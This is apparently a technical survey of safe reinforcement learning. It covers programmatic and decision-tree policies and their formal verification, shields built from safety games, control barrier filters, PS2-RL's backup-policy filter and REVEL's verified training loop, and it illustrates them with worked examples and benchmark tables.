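Programs can express some policies more compactly than trees with constant leaves. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) introduced *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, in which a person defines a small programming language for the task and the learner searches for a good policy in that language. Small changes to a program can change its behaviour abruptly, so it is difficult to search directly for high reward. Their algorithm therefore trains a network first, then modifies a program step by step to bring its actions closer to the network's. A later method, PROPEL, alternates between improving the network and converting it back into a program. In a car-racing simulator, the programs could drive more smoothly than the networks and adapted better to unfamiliar tracks. But Bastani and colleagues note that neural networks outperformed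 these programs even on cart-pole.

*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that, like VIPER, leaves the proof until the policy is finished. The method searches for a program and an inductive invariant together. A person supplies a template for each, such as a linear formula for the action and a polynomial inequality for the invariant, and the algorithm finds the coefficients.

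The one-dimensional system from the beginning of the report shows why the program and the invariant should be chosen together. Suppose the program is a = kx and the invariant is |x| ≤ c. For the invariant to be inductive, c must lie between 0.5 and 1 and satisfy |1 + k|c + 0.1 ≤ c. If the program that best imitates the network has k = −0.05, the second condition requires c to be at least 2, so no invariant of this form exists. With k = −0.5, any c between 0.5 and 1 works.

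In a harder system, there may be no single formula that is provably safe from every starting state, so Zhu and colleagues' algorithm works region by region. It picks a starting state that no invariant covers yet and looks for a program that imitates the network and has an invariant covering all the starting states. If the proof fails, it tries again with a smaller region around the chosen state. Once it has a proof, it stores the program with its invariant, looks for a counterexample in the form of a starting state outside all the invariants found so far, and continues the search from there. The result is a chain of conditions of the form "if the state is in φ₁, use program 1; otherwise, if it is in φ₂, use program 2". This combined program is safe for all time because each program keeps the system inside its own invariant, and if the system enters an earlier invariant in the chain, the program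 for that invariant takes over and keeps it there.

This is stronger than a proof for ten steps, but it depends on the templates. If they are too simple, the search can fail even when a safe policy exists, but richer templates have more coefficients to determine.

### Learning a symbolic policy without a neural teacher

A tree copied from a network is limited by how well it can imitate behaviour that was optimised for a different kind of policy. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2025) presents SYMPOL, which trains the tree directly. Standard algorithms improve a policy by following gradients, but a test such as "is the angle below −0.014?" has no useful gradient, because its result stays the same for almost every small change to the threshold and then jumps. SYMPOL uses the exact tree to choose actions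 but replaces each test with a smooth approximation when it computes gradients. This allows PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, to adjust the thresholds, the choice of variable at each node and the actions at the leaves. The trained policy is already a tree, so nothing is lost in a later conversion. König and colleagues began their cart-pole experiments with SYMPOL trees that scored an average of 496 out of 500.

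Programs pose a similar problem, because the learner must choose their structure as well as their numerical parameters. One approach trains a weighted mixture of many possible programs and then keeps only the most probable one. This can hurt performance, because the discarded programs also contributed to the mixture's results. *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) gives an example in which a four-legged robot runs to random targets. Performance fell sharply when the mixture was converted to a single program halfway through training, and the remaining training did not restore it.

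DiPRL makes the mixture concentrate on one program during training by penalising its entropy H, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. The most probable program always has a probability of at least e^(−H), so the conversion discards at most 1 − e^(−H) of the total. If two programs have probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, the conversion discards 40 per cent. If they have 99 and 1 per cent, H is about 0.056 and the bound is about 5 per cent. Hu and colleagues found that the resulting programs performed about as well as neural policies. For cart-pole, DiPRL found a program with a single condition:

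if −0.16 − 0.31x − 2.1v − 6.6θ − 2.3ω > 0, push left; otherwise push right

Here x and v are the position and speed of the cart, and θ and ω are the angle and angular speed of the pole. The program scored the maximum of 500 in tests. Its two regions meet along a slanted boundary that depends on all four variables. A tree that tests one variable at a time can only approximate this boundary with a staircase of boxes. If each variable has ten steps, the staircase needs on the order of 10 boxes in two dimensions and 1,000 in four.

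Symbolic policies can also be learned without gradients. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, search for short programs that assign jobs to machines in a factory. The method randomly changes a program's structure, tunes its numbers and keeps the best version. The programs choose among scheduling rules that factories already use, such as "shortest processing time first". With only 100 training episodes, they outperformed both these rules and neural schedulers. Demirović, Schilling and Lukina (2024), in *In Search of Trees*, search directly for decision trees to control systems whose equations are unknown. They point out that imitation needs an accurate policy to copy, which may be hard to obtain, and that it may not guarantee the tree's size or quality.

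### How much return a small tree gives up

On simple tasks, a decision tree can perform as well as its teacher, the neural network it imitates. The performance gap is larger for simulated robots with many joints, such as the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, and Walker2d, a two-legged walker. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) converted networks for ten tasks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. The table combines some of their results with those of Bastani and colleagues, whose node counts have been converted to leaf counts.

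| Task | Source | Network's return | Tree's return | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (moving right) | Bastani and colleagues | 200 | 200 | 2 |
| Simplified Pong | Bastani and colleagues | 250 | 250 | 16 |
| Atari Pong | Bastani and colleagues | 21 | 21 | 385 |
| Half-cheetah | Bastani and colleagues | 4,189 | 4,014 | 4,879 |
| Cart-pole (standard) | Ringer and Tokic | 500 | 488 | up to 1,024 |
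| Half-cheetah | Ringer and Tokic | 8,898 | 5,023 | up to 1,024 |
| Walker2d | Ringer and Tokic | 3,917 | 1,815 | up to 1,024 |

The two half-cheetah trees retain 96 and 56 per cent of their teachers' returns. The second had fewer leaves and a much better teacher, so it is unclear how much of the drop in return is due to its size. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the limit on leaves caused the loss. The larger tree would be difficult to verify over several time steps, because a set of states that reached all 4,879 of its leaves could split into almost 24 million pieces within two steps. Bastani and colleagues did not attempt a proof for it.

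Pruning can shrink a tree after training. The best of the methods that Ringer and Tokic compared removes the nodes that the policy visits least often, runs the smaller tree and keeps the change if the return stays above a threshold. On a continuous version of the lunar-lander task, it reduced a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, while the average return fell from 237 to 206. However, returns varied widely between episodes, and some trees of intermediate size scored below 140. Choosing nodes this way is also a safety risk, because a branch that handles a rare emergency is rarely visited and a few test episodes may not include that emergency. A verifier therefore has to check the pruned tree again.

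*dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that builds small decision trees with a guarantee on their value. It works on Markov decision processes with finitely many states and known transition probabilities. A model checker, a program that computes the probabilities of outcomes from the model instead of estimating them by sampling, first finds an optimal policy. The tool then builds a small tree, and the model checker confirms that the tree's value from the starting state is within ε of the optimum.

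One example from Kinská and colleagues is a robot on a hillside grid that must reach a repair site without hitting an obstacle, and that slides downhill on 10 per cent of its moves. An exact tree for the optimal policy had 33 nodes. Leaving out decisions that do not matter, such as those for states the robot never reaches, reduced it to 21 with no loss. When the probability of success was allowed to fall by up to 0.001, five nodes were enough. With a tolerance of ε = 0.01, almost half of the benchmark problems needed only one node, meaning that a single action was nearly optimal everywhere. Because the guarantee is probabilistic, the five-node tree is allowed a slightly higher risk of sliding into an obstacle, which a worst-case specification would forbid. Even with a complete model, finding the smallest tree is NP-complete, so the tool uses heuristics to keep trees small.

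### Checking a tree over many steps

Replacing a neural network with a decision tree makes each decision easy to check, but verifying the system it controls over many steps remains hard. Schilling and colleagues prove that the safety of a system controlled by a decision tree is undecidable in general, even for the simplest dynamics, so no algorithm can give the correct answer in every case. For a finite horizon the problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as the NP-complete problem of checking one decision of a ReLU network.

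If time advances in discrete steps, a verifier can write all the steps as one large formula and pass it to a solver. But physical systems move continuously, while the policy acts only at fixed intervals. In the cart-pole example at the start of this section, the tree reads the state every 0.02 seconds and holds the force constant in between. A proof that covers only those moments would miss a pole that crossed its limit and came back between two readings. Schilling and colleagues avoid this by computing sets that contain the whole continuous motion. Whenever the tree chooses a new action, they split the current set using the tree's tests and continue separately with the part that reaches each leaf.

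They applied this method to trees trained to imitate neural networks. A standard problem for such proofs is mountain car, in which a weak engine has to rock a car back and forth to get it out of a valley. According to König and colleagues, the proofs of Schilling and colleagues and a comparable proof for a neural network covered only 15 to 30 per cent of the usual starting positions.

Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, verify tree ensembles without fixing the horizon. An ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees and can represent more complicated behaviour than one small tree. But the simple leaf-by-leaf check no longer works, because the action depends on a combination of leaves, one from each tree. Fifty trees with eight leaves each have up to 8⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, combinations.

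Jain and colleagues adapt predicate abstraction, which others had already used for neural policies. The verifier groups states by which conditions they satisfy from a list, such as "the speed is above 2". For each pair of groups, it uses a solver to check whether the policy can take the system from some state in the first group to some state in the second, and draws an arrow if it can. If no path of arrows leads from a group with starting states to a group with unsafe ones, the policy is safe for any number of steps. False alarms are possible, because two consecutive arrows may rely on different states in the group they share. With k conditions there can be up to 2ᵏ groups, and each possible arrow requires a call to the solver.

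Most of the computation therefore happens in the solver. Jain and colleagues found that Veritas, a solver designed for tree ensembles, was far faster than Z3 and the commercial optimiser Gurobi. They also found that tree ensembles were much faster to verify than neural policies of comparable quality.

### Does the proof apply to the network?

A proof about a decision tree copied from a neural network covers only the tree. The losing position in simplified Pong shows that either one can fail in a state where the other succeeds. Developers who want to rely on the proof therefore have to deploy the tree, even if it earns a lower return than the network.

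The exception is an exact conversion, where the tree chooses the same action as the network in every state. A proof about the tree then also holds for the network, which can stay in use. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that does this for ReLU networks with discrete actions. The tree first tests whether each unit of the network is on or off. Each test is a linear condition on the state, because the earlier tests have settled which earlier units are on. The tree then tests which output is largest, and that gives the action at the leaf. The algorithm uses linear programming to omit branches that no state can reach.

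The conversion writes out the combinations of modes that occur, so the tree can become very large. For a fixed number of inputs n and hidden layers h, the bound that Chang and colleagues prove grows as the layer width raised to the power nh. With two hidden layers, doubling the width multiplies the bound by 2⁸ = 256 for four inputs and by about a million for ten. Their networks were small enough that every conversion took less than a minute.

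When Chang and colleagues computed reachable sets step by step, verifying the trees was up to 21 times faster than verifying the networks on mountain car, over 200 steps, and up to twice as fast on cart-pole, over 25 steps. When they put the whole horizon into one formula, verifying even a three-leaf tree for mountain car exceeded the limit of 60,000 seconds beyond 64 steps, and verifying the equivalent network, which had a single hidden unit, exceeded it beyond 38. On cart-pole, they could not verify either networks or trees this way beyond ten steps. They used their own solver and did not compare it extensively with specialised neural-network verifiers, so the speed-ups may be smaller against current tools.

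VIPER and exact conversion both start from a trained network, so neither protects the system during training. Applying VIPER after every update would take a lot of computation. For Pong, a single extraction took 80 rounds of ten episodes each, not counting verification.

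## Can safety be enforced on a policy that is never verified?

Because a shield checks each action separately, it can protect an agent starting with the first training episode, whatever policy proposes the actions. The shield for the one-dimensional system relied on the set φ = [−1, 1], where every state has an action that keeps the system in the set. Such a set is easy to guess in one dimension, but for most systems someone has to compute it.

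### Shield synthesis as a game

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute this set by solving a game. The agent chooses an action, and an opponent who plays the environment chooses the next state from those the worst-case model allows. The agent loses if the play ever violates the specification, so a winning strategy is safe for every outcome the model allows.

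The computation starts from the automaton of the specification, which has an error state for violations. It also needs an abstraction, a worst-case model with finitely many states that allows everything the real environment can do but may leave out most of the detail. The algorithm forms the product of the two and repeatedly removes states from which the environment could force a violation:

- W₀ is the set of all product states without a violation.
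- Wₖ₊₁ is the set of states s in Wₖ for which some action a satisfies P#(s, a) ⊆ Wₖ.

The sets shrink until a round removes nothing. The final set W, the winning region, contains exactly the states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever in the model. The shield permits action a in state s if P#(s, a) ⊆ W. Every state in W has at least one permitted action, and W is an inductive invariant for every policy that starts in W and obeys the shield.

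For example, a robot might operate in a corridor of six cells. At each step it can move left, move right or wait, and moving left in cell 1 leaves it where it is. Cell 6 is a stairwell that it must never enter. The floor is wet in cells 4 and 5, where the robot may slide one cell to the right whatever it tries to do. Cell 3 contains a hot plate, on which the robot must not spend more than two consecutive steps. The automaton counts those steps, so cell 3 appears twice in the product, once for each count.

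W₀ excludes cell 6 and the error state for staying on the plate too long. The first round removes cell 5, because any action there may end in the stairwell. The second removes cell 4, because any action there may end in cell 5. The third removes nothing, since the robot can always go left from cell 3. The resulting shield permits these actions:

| State | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| Cell 1 | left, wait, right |
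| Cell 2 | left, wait, right |
| Cell 3, first step on the plate | left, wait |
| Cell 3, second step on the plate | left |

Moving from cell 3 to cell 4 does not itself violate anything, and the earliest possible fall is two steps later. The shield blocks the move because no action in cell 4 can rule out that fall.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, a later violation would be possible whatever the agent did next. A vague abstraction therefore produces a strict shield. If nobody knew which cells were wet, the model would have to allow for sliding in every cell, and the winning region would be empty.

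One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank whose inlet valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Up to 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out at any time. The shield blocks the valve from opening above 93 litres, because six litres could flow in before the valve may close again. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three litres could drain out in the three seconds it must then stay closed. The product has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

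With suitable bookkeeping, the computation takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions in the product, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The size of the agent's network does not affect this time. The number of states still grows exponentially with the number of variables in the abstraction, but the abstraction can omit everything irrelevant to safety. For a delivery drone that must not hit buildings, it can leave out the temperature and the delivery address. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods handle models with billions of states and warn that real applications may need far more. On a grid with 100 cells per variable, billions of states allow only four or five continuous variables.

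### How a shield affects learning

A shield can act before or after the agent's choice. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent propose anything and replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one. A post-shield is easier to add to an existing algorithm, but the designer must decide what the agent should learn from a proposed action that was replaced.

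Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to train an agent when a shield replaces its forbidden action with a safe one. The first is to penalize the agent for the forbidden action, which teaches it to propose such actions less often but does not guarantee that it stops. The second is to credit the forbidden action with the reward that the replacement earned. This gives the agent no reason to avoid the forbidden action, and the final policy may rely on being corrected. With either method, the shield has to stay in place after training.

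In one of their experiments, a network learned to steer a car around a block without hitting the walls. The unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster. Shields often speed up learning because the agent spends no time on situations it has to avoid anyway. Könighofer and colleagues caution that shields can also hinder learning, since experience of unsafe states can help an agent generalise and a restrictive shield may keep it from finding the best behaviour.

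A shield of this kind enforces only safety properties, whose violations always show up within a finite time. The corridor robot could satisfy its shield by waiting in cell 1 forever. If the robot is supposed to reach a destination eventually, the shield can at most keep it out of states from which the destination is unreachable, such as being too far away to get there on its remaining battery charge. Forcing the robot to make progress is harder, because at any moment it might still reach the destination without intervention.

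### Shields that accept some risk

Absolute safety is sometimes impossible. A drone cannot rule out a collision with another aircraft that behaves erratically, and a sensor that may fail at any moment can make the winning region empty. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced shields for such cases. These shields use the transition probabilities P instead of the worst-case model. Let mₕ(s) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps from s. It equals 1 in unsafe states, m₀ is 0 in all others, and elsewhere

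mₕ(s) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) mₕ₋₁(s′), summed over the possible next states s′.

The shield permits an action if the risk after taking it, assuming the safest possible behaviour from then on, is at most a threshold ε. Computation time grows in proportion to the numbers of states, actions and steps. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a finite horizon, such as the length of a mission, because even a very unlikely event becomes almost certain if the system runs long enough.

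Suppose the corridor robot slides on 10 per cent of its steps on the wet floor. If it enters cell 4 and then heads back left as fast as it can, it falls with a probability of about 1.1 per cent. A shield with a risk threshold of ε = 0.03 therefore lets it enter cell 4. From cell 5 even the safest action leaves a risk of 11 per cent, so the shield forbids moving there deliberately. The robot may still slide there from cell 4, and then no action meets the threshold, so the designers have to specify a fallback, such as the least risky action available.

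In a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone delivered a package between buildings while the wind blew it off course in 5 per cent of its moves. The shield looked 20 steps ahead. With the threshold ε set to 0, the drone took a long detour around a building and earned less reward. With ε at 0.03 and 0.05, it flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone, and learned faster than both the unshielded drone and the drone with ε = 0.

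However, the threshold does not limit the total risk. In another of their examples, an agent makes four decisions in a row. Action A is safe, action B has a 10 per cent chance of failure, and the overall risk must not exceed 10 per cent. The agent may therefore use B only once. But the shield permits B every time, because the agent could choose A from then on. An agent that always chooses B has a 34 per cent chance of failing. A shield could avoid this by tracking the risks already taken, but such shields are hard to compute and tend to be too restrictive. Forbidding B works here, but in other problems the same rule would leave the agent with no permitted action.

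### Monitors from a theorem prover

Shield synthesis enumerates states, so it needs a finite model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) avoids the enumeration by proving safety symbolically. In its method, justified speculative control, an engineer describes the system as a loop in which a controller picks one of several actions and the physics then follows differential equations. The engineer uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for such systems, to prove that the loop never reaches an unsafe state, however many times it repeats. ModelPlex then turns the model into monitors, which are formulas that a computer can evaluate at every step.

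The controller monitor checks whether the proved controller could have chosen a given action. In Fulton and Platzer's example, a car follows another at distance d, and the relative speed v is negative when the gap is closing. The follower can widen the gap with relative acceleration A or close it with −B, and it keeps each choice for up to T seconds. It may choose −B if

d + vT − BT²/2 ≥ (v − BT)²/(2A).

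The left side is the gap after T seconds, and the right side is the distance the follower then needs to cancel its closing speed. If A is 2 m/s², B is 1 m/s², T is one second and the gap is closing at 4 m/s, the follower may close the gap further only if the gap is at least 10.75 metres. One proof covers all positive values of A, B and T and all infinitely many states, without a grid.

This efficiency depends on an engineer finding a model simple enough to verify. The model here is two cars on a straight line. Fulton and Platzer acknowledge that detailed physical models take a lot of work to develop and are often intractable to verify.

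In the experiment, a monitored and an unmonitored agent each learned with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, for 100,000 steps. The researchers then tested both policies from 12,848 starting positions. The unmonitored policy crashed in 10,492 of these tests and the monitored policy in none. The monitor prevented crashes, but the agent did not learn to follow the car in front well. It kept a steady distance in only 473 tests, and in all the others it braked so often that it lost the car. The unmonitored policy kept a steady distance in even fewer, 72.

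A proof applies only while the environment matches its model. In shield synthesis, if the real environment makes a move that the abstraction excludes, the agent wins the game by definition, and the guarantee ends without warning. Justified speculative control adds a model monitor that compares each observed step with the differential equations. If they disagree, the agent may choose any action, even one the controller monitor would forbid, because the proof no longer shows which actions are safe. This is logically consistent, but for a real car, a fixed emergency response such as braking seems a better default.

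Fulton and Platzer tested this case by shifting the cars' relative position by two units in 5 per cent of steps. The monitored policy crashed from 5 starting positions and the unmonitored one from 10,561. In a test with shifts in half of all steps, rewarding the agent for returning to states that fit the model reduced the number of crashes from 41 to 34. These test results are encouraging, but no proof supports them.

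### When the state comes from a camera

The monitors above take exact positions and speeds as inputs, which a robot with a camera has to estimate. Alshiekh and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment on the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The agent received only the screen image, but the shield read the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator.

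*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Hunt and colleagues, extends this kind of safe exploration to agents that learn from camera images. The safety proof is still about objects with positions and speeds, which must be extracted from the image, so the proof applies only if the extraction is correct or its error has a known limit. If the error is limited, the shield only needs a safety margin. In the one-dimensional system, if the estimate of x may be off by up to 0.05, the shield can accept an action a when the estimate plus a lies within 0.85 of zero instead of 0.9.

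Such a margin does not help if the vision system misses an obstacle entirely. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield cannot guarantee that a vision system classifies an object correctly. That guarantee would require verifying a large image network, the kind of problem shields are meant to avoid.

Even perfect sensors may show only part of the state, in which case a shield has to choose actions that are safe in every state the system might be in. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* explains that, for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), computing policies that must reach a goal and avoid unsafe states is EXPTIME-complete. Every algorithm for the problem therefore needs exponential time in the worst case, though methods based on logical solvers often do much better in practice.

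### Control barrier functions as filters

For machines with continuous motion, control engineers often describe the safe region with a control barrier function h. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 form a set that the system can always stay in. The dynamics usually have the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where ẋ is the rate of change of the state and u is the action. Such systems are called control-affine because the action enters linearly. A safety filter permits an action if

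∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The first term is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition lets h fall quickly when the system is far from the boundary, but not at all when it is on the boundary. Suppose a cart at distance d from a wall directly controls its speed u towards the wall. With h = d and α(h) = h, the condition becomes u ≤ d, so the cart may approach at up to 2 m/s from two metres away and up to 0.5 m/s from half a metre. If the policy proposes a forbidden action, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted one. Finding that action is a small optimisation problem, because the condition is linear in u.

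Finding h is the hard part. If the cart can control only its acceleration, within limits, h = d is no longer valid, because a fast cart close to the wall cannot stop in time. A valid h must include the braking distance, as the formula for the two cars does. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) write in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* that constructing and verifying such functions becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows, and that the results are often overly cautious.

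### Replacing the invariant with a way back

A backup policy can make it unnecessary to compute the safe region in advance. In Osbert Bastani's model predictive shielding, the shield simulates one step of the proposed action, followed by the backup policy. If the backup policy safely returns the system to a region already proved safe, the shield allows the action. Otherwise the backup policy controls the next step. The system therefore always has a tested way back, either from the new simulation or from an earlier one.

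PS2-RL, the method of Yun and colleagues, combines this idea with control barrier functions. An engineer first certifies a small base set B around an equilibrium, such as hovering for a quadrotor, by using a Lyapunov function to prove that a linear controller keeps the system in B. This is the only region that needs a conventional proof.

The researchers then train a neural backup policy to bring the system into B. A trajectory that arrives safely after N steps has value βᴺ, with β between 0 and 1, so earlier arrival is worth more. A trajectory that enters an unsafe state or never arrives has value zero. For a time limit T, the recoverable set C_T contains every state from which the backup trajectory stays safe and is in B at time T.

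The backup network doesn't need to be verified because, in a known, deterministic system, a single simulation shows whether it recovers from the current state. If it does, it also recovers from every later point on the same trajectory, and the base controller takes over once the system reaches B. The system can therefore always stay in C_T, even though nobody has computed the set's shape. A poorly trained backup network makes C_T smaller, which restricts the agent more but does not make it less safe.

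At each decision the filter carries out three operations:

1. It simulates the backup trajectory from the current state and calculates how each point on it would shift if the current state changed slightly.
2. It turns each point into a linear inequality for the action, which limits how fast the safety margin at that point may shrink. A further inequality does the same for arrival in B.
3. It projects the proposed action onto the permitted set by choosing the nearest action that satisfies all the inequalities.

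The backup policy's own action always satisfies the constraints, so the filter always finds a solution. Model predictive shielding has to accept or replace an action as a whole, while the projection can make the smallest change necessary.

The projection is also differentiable, so a standard algorithm can train the main policy with the filter in place. Yun and colleagues prove that the filter makes any policy safe if the system starts in C_T. They also prove that, under standard assumptions about the networks, networks with the filter can approximate every policy that meets the filter's conditions. The filter may still exclude the best safe policy, because that policy might pass through states from which this backup policy cannot return.

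### The quadrotor experiment

Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, with three for position, three for velocity and four for orientation. It had to fly a vertical loop with a radius of 1.5 metres while turning upside down. The top of the loop was 3.5 metres high, but the height limit was 3 metres, so the quadrotor could not follow the path exactly. Yun and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds and tested each trained policy in 1,000 episodes. In a simpler task, a wheeled vehicle with three state variables followed a winding path that repeatedly left the vehicle's lane.

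| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| High penalty for violations | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Control barrier function | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
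| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The learned backup policy explains much of the improvement. On the quadrotor, it could recover from 84 per cent of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60 per cent for the hand-designed policy. Near the ceiling, where the loop is hardest, it could recover from 69.3 per cent, compared with 35.5 per cent. The control barrier function performed poorly because its condition could use only thrust, not rotation, to keep the quadrotor below the ceiling.

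Model predictive shielding was safe in every quadrotor episode, but its position error was more than three times that of PS2-RL, even though its backup policy had more time to recover. With the same method, the vehicle left its lane in 2.2 per cent of episodes, once by 67 centimetres. A theoretical guarantee can evidently fail in an implementation that acts only at fixed intervals. Yun and colleagues implemented all the competing methods themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful.

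A high penalty alone kept the quadrotor below the ceiling in 99.9 per cent of episodes, and the worst violation was 4 millimetres. By themselves, 10,000 safe episodes would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the average failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, so the stronger claim for PS2-RL depends on the theorem and its assumptions.

The computation is modest. On a single graphics processor, training took 40 minutes for the backup policy and 12.75 hours for the main policy, and each decision takes 0.62 milliseconds. The quadrotor's filter checks 110 inequalities, of which 101 apply to points on the backup trajectory, one to arrival, and eight to the limits on the four controls. Adding two walls raised the number to 312, but increased the main policy's training time by only 13 per cent and the time per decision by 32 per cent.

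For large systems, calculating how the trajectory changes with the state takes the most computation. The amount grows as Nn³, where N is the number of simulated steps and n the number of state variables, so doubling n multiplies it by eight. On a grid with 100 cells per variable, going from ten variables to twenty would multiply the number of cells by 10²⁰. The difficulty in larger systems may instead be that reinforcement learning fails to find a backup policy that recovers from enough states.

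### Assumptions behind the low cost

PS2-RL is fast because it simulates one trajectory, whereas most of the methods discussed earlier compute a set of reachable states. Simulating only one trajectory requires known, deterministic dynamics. If an unpredictable gust can push the quadrotor, the backup policy has to recover under every possible gust, and one simulation cannot show that it does. The filter would have to compute a set of trajectories at every decision, and over-approximation errors would grow as they do in reachability analysis. The guarantee so far covers only a simulated quadrotor in still air, and Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics, camera-based constraints and hardware tests to future work.

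The theory also requires control-affine dynamics, although a simulator that can compute derivatives could replace the written equations. The filter checks the backup trajectory only at separate points in time, and the controller acts only at fixed intervals. The proof extends to the moments in between only if the dynamics are smooth enough and the controller is fast enough.

Engineers can test some of these assumptions before deployment, but the filter has to run for as long as the system does. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from a quadrotor policy trained with it, no episode was safe. The policy had learned to aim for the forbidden part of the loop, with the filter holding it back. They also trained a policy without the filter and added it afterwards. Every episode was then safe, but the tracking errors were 41 to 45 per cent larger than with a policy trained with the filter.

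## How can a verifier run inside the training loop?

Engineers usually compute a shield before training and leave it unchanged while the agent learns. REVEL (Anderson et al., 2020) replaces its shield several times during training and proves each replacement safe. Verifying the neural network after every update would take too long, so REVEL's verifier examines only the shield, which is piecewise linear. The scheme for moving between the network and the shield comes from PROPEL, an earlier method with no safety requirement.

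### PROPEL and mirror descent over policies

Gradient descent works poorly on programs, so *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) treats programs as a small set inside a larger set of policies that also includes neural networks. Its algorithm, PROPEL, improves the policy in the larger set, then replaces it with the nearest program.

Each round begins with an update. The program π stays fixed while a network f learns a correction to it, so that the agent acts according to

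h(s) = π(s) + λf(s),

where λ is a small positive weight. Any standard policy-gradient algorithm can train f. PROPEL then carries out a projection, in which it searches for a new program that imitates h. The imitation procedure is similar to VIPER's, with h as the teacher. The next round starts from the new program.

This alternation is a form of mirror descent, an optimisation method for problems with constraints. Mirror descent takes a gradient step that ignores the constraint, then moves to the closest permitted point. It measures closeness with a Bregman divergence,

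D(u, v) = R(u) − R(v) − ⟨∇R(v), u − v⟩,

where R is a convex function that the designer chooses. For R(u) = ½‖u‖², the divergence is half the squared distance between u and v, so the projection picks the permitted point at the smallest ordinary distance. In PROPEL the points are whole policies, and imitation finds the nearest program only approximately.

VIPER and the 2018 method of Verma, Murali and colleagues perform a single projection from a finished network. PROPEL repeats the projection, which helped in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. On one track, the median lap time over 25 runs was 108 seconds for the 2018 method, 94 seconds for PROPEL and 79 seconds for networks trained with DDPG. On the longest track, the DDPG networks crashed in 92 per cent of runs and PROPEL's programs in 16 per cent. Some of this reliability came from the slow but safe hand-written controller that PROPEL started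 with. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from DDPG networks instead, it also failed on several tracks.

The programs' advantage over networks on unfamiliar tracks may have little to do with their being programs. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) reports a test of the 2018 method with a changed reward, which made the neural policies drive more slowly. Of the networks trained on one track, 76 per cent then managed a second track and 69 per cent a third.

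PROPEL's programs are simple enough to verify, and the solver Z3 proved a smoothness property of one of them in half a second. But the policy that acts during an update is the sum π(s) + λf(s), and a proof about π does not cover it. In the earlier one-dimensional system, action a takes state x to x + a + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, and states beyond ±1 are unsafe. The program a = −0.5x is safe, and at x = 0.9 it outputs −0.45. If the network adds 0.6, the next state is 1.05 before any disturbance. A verifier would have to bound the network's output over every state to rule this out.

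### The accept-or-reject rule

REVEL replaces PROPEL's sum with a switch. Its combined policy consists of a network f, a shield g and an inductive invariant φ that proves the shield safe:

h(s) = f(s) if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, and h(s) = g(s) otherwise.

The condition in this rule is the monitor. The agent takes the network's action only if every next state possible under the worst-case model is in φ.

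In the one-dimensional system, let the shield be a = −0.5x and let φ be [−1, 1]. Suppose the network proposes the action 0.3 at x = 0.5. The next state would lie in [0.7, 0.9], so the monitor accepts. If the network proposes 0.45, the next state would lie in [0.85, 1.05], and the monitor rejects the action because the state could exceed 1. The shield then chooses −0.25, which leads to a state in [0.15, 0.35]. If w is uniform, the rejected action would have kept the state in φ three times out of four, but a worst-case guarantee must hold for every possible w.

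The safety proof for h has two cases. If the agent takes the network's action from a state in φ, the monitor has just confirmed that the next state is also in φ. If it takes the shield's action, the next state is in φ because φ is an invariant for g. Either way the system stays in φ, which contains no unsafe states.

This argument holds for any function f, even a network with random weights. A gradient update changes f but not g or φ, so the same proof still applies after thousands of updates. The network's size hardly matters either, because the monitor needs the network's output only at the current state.

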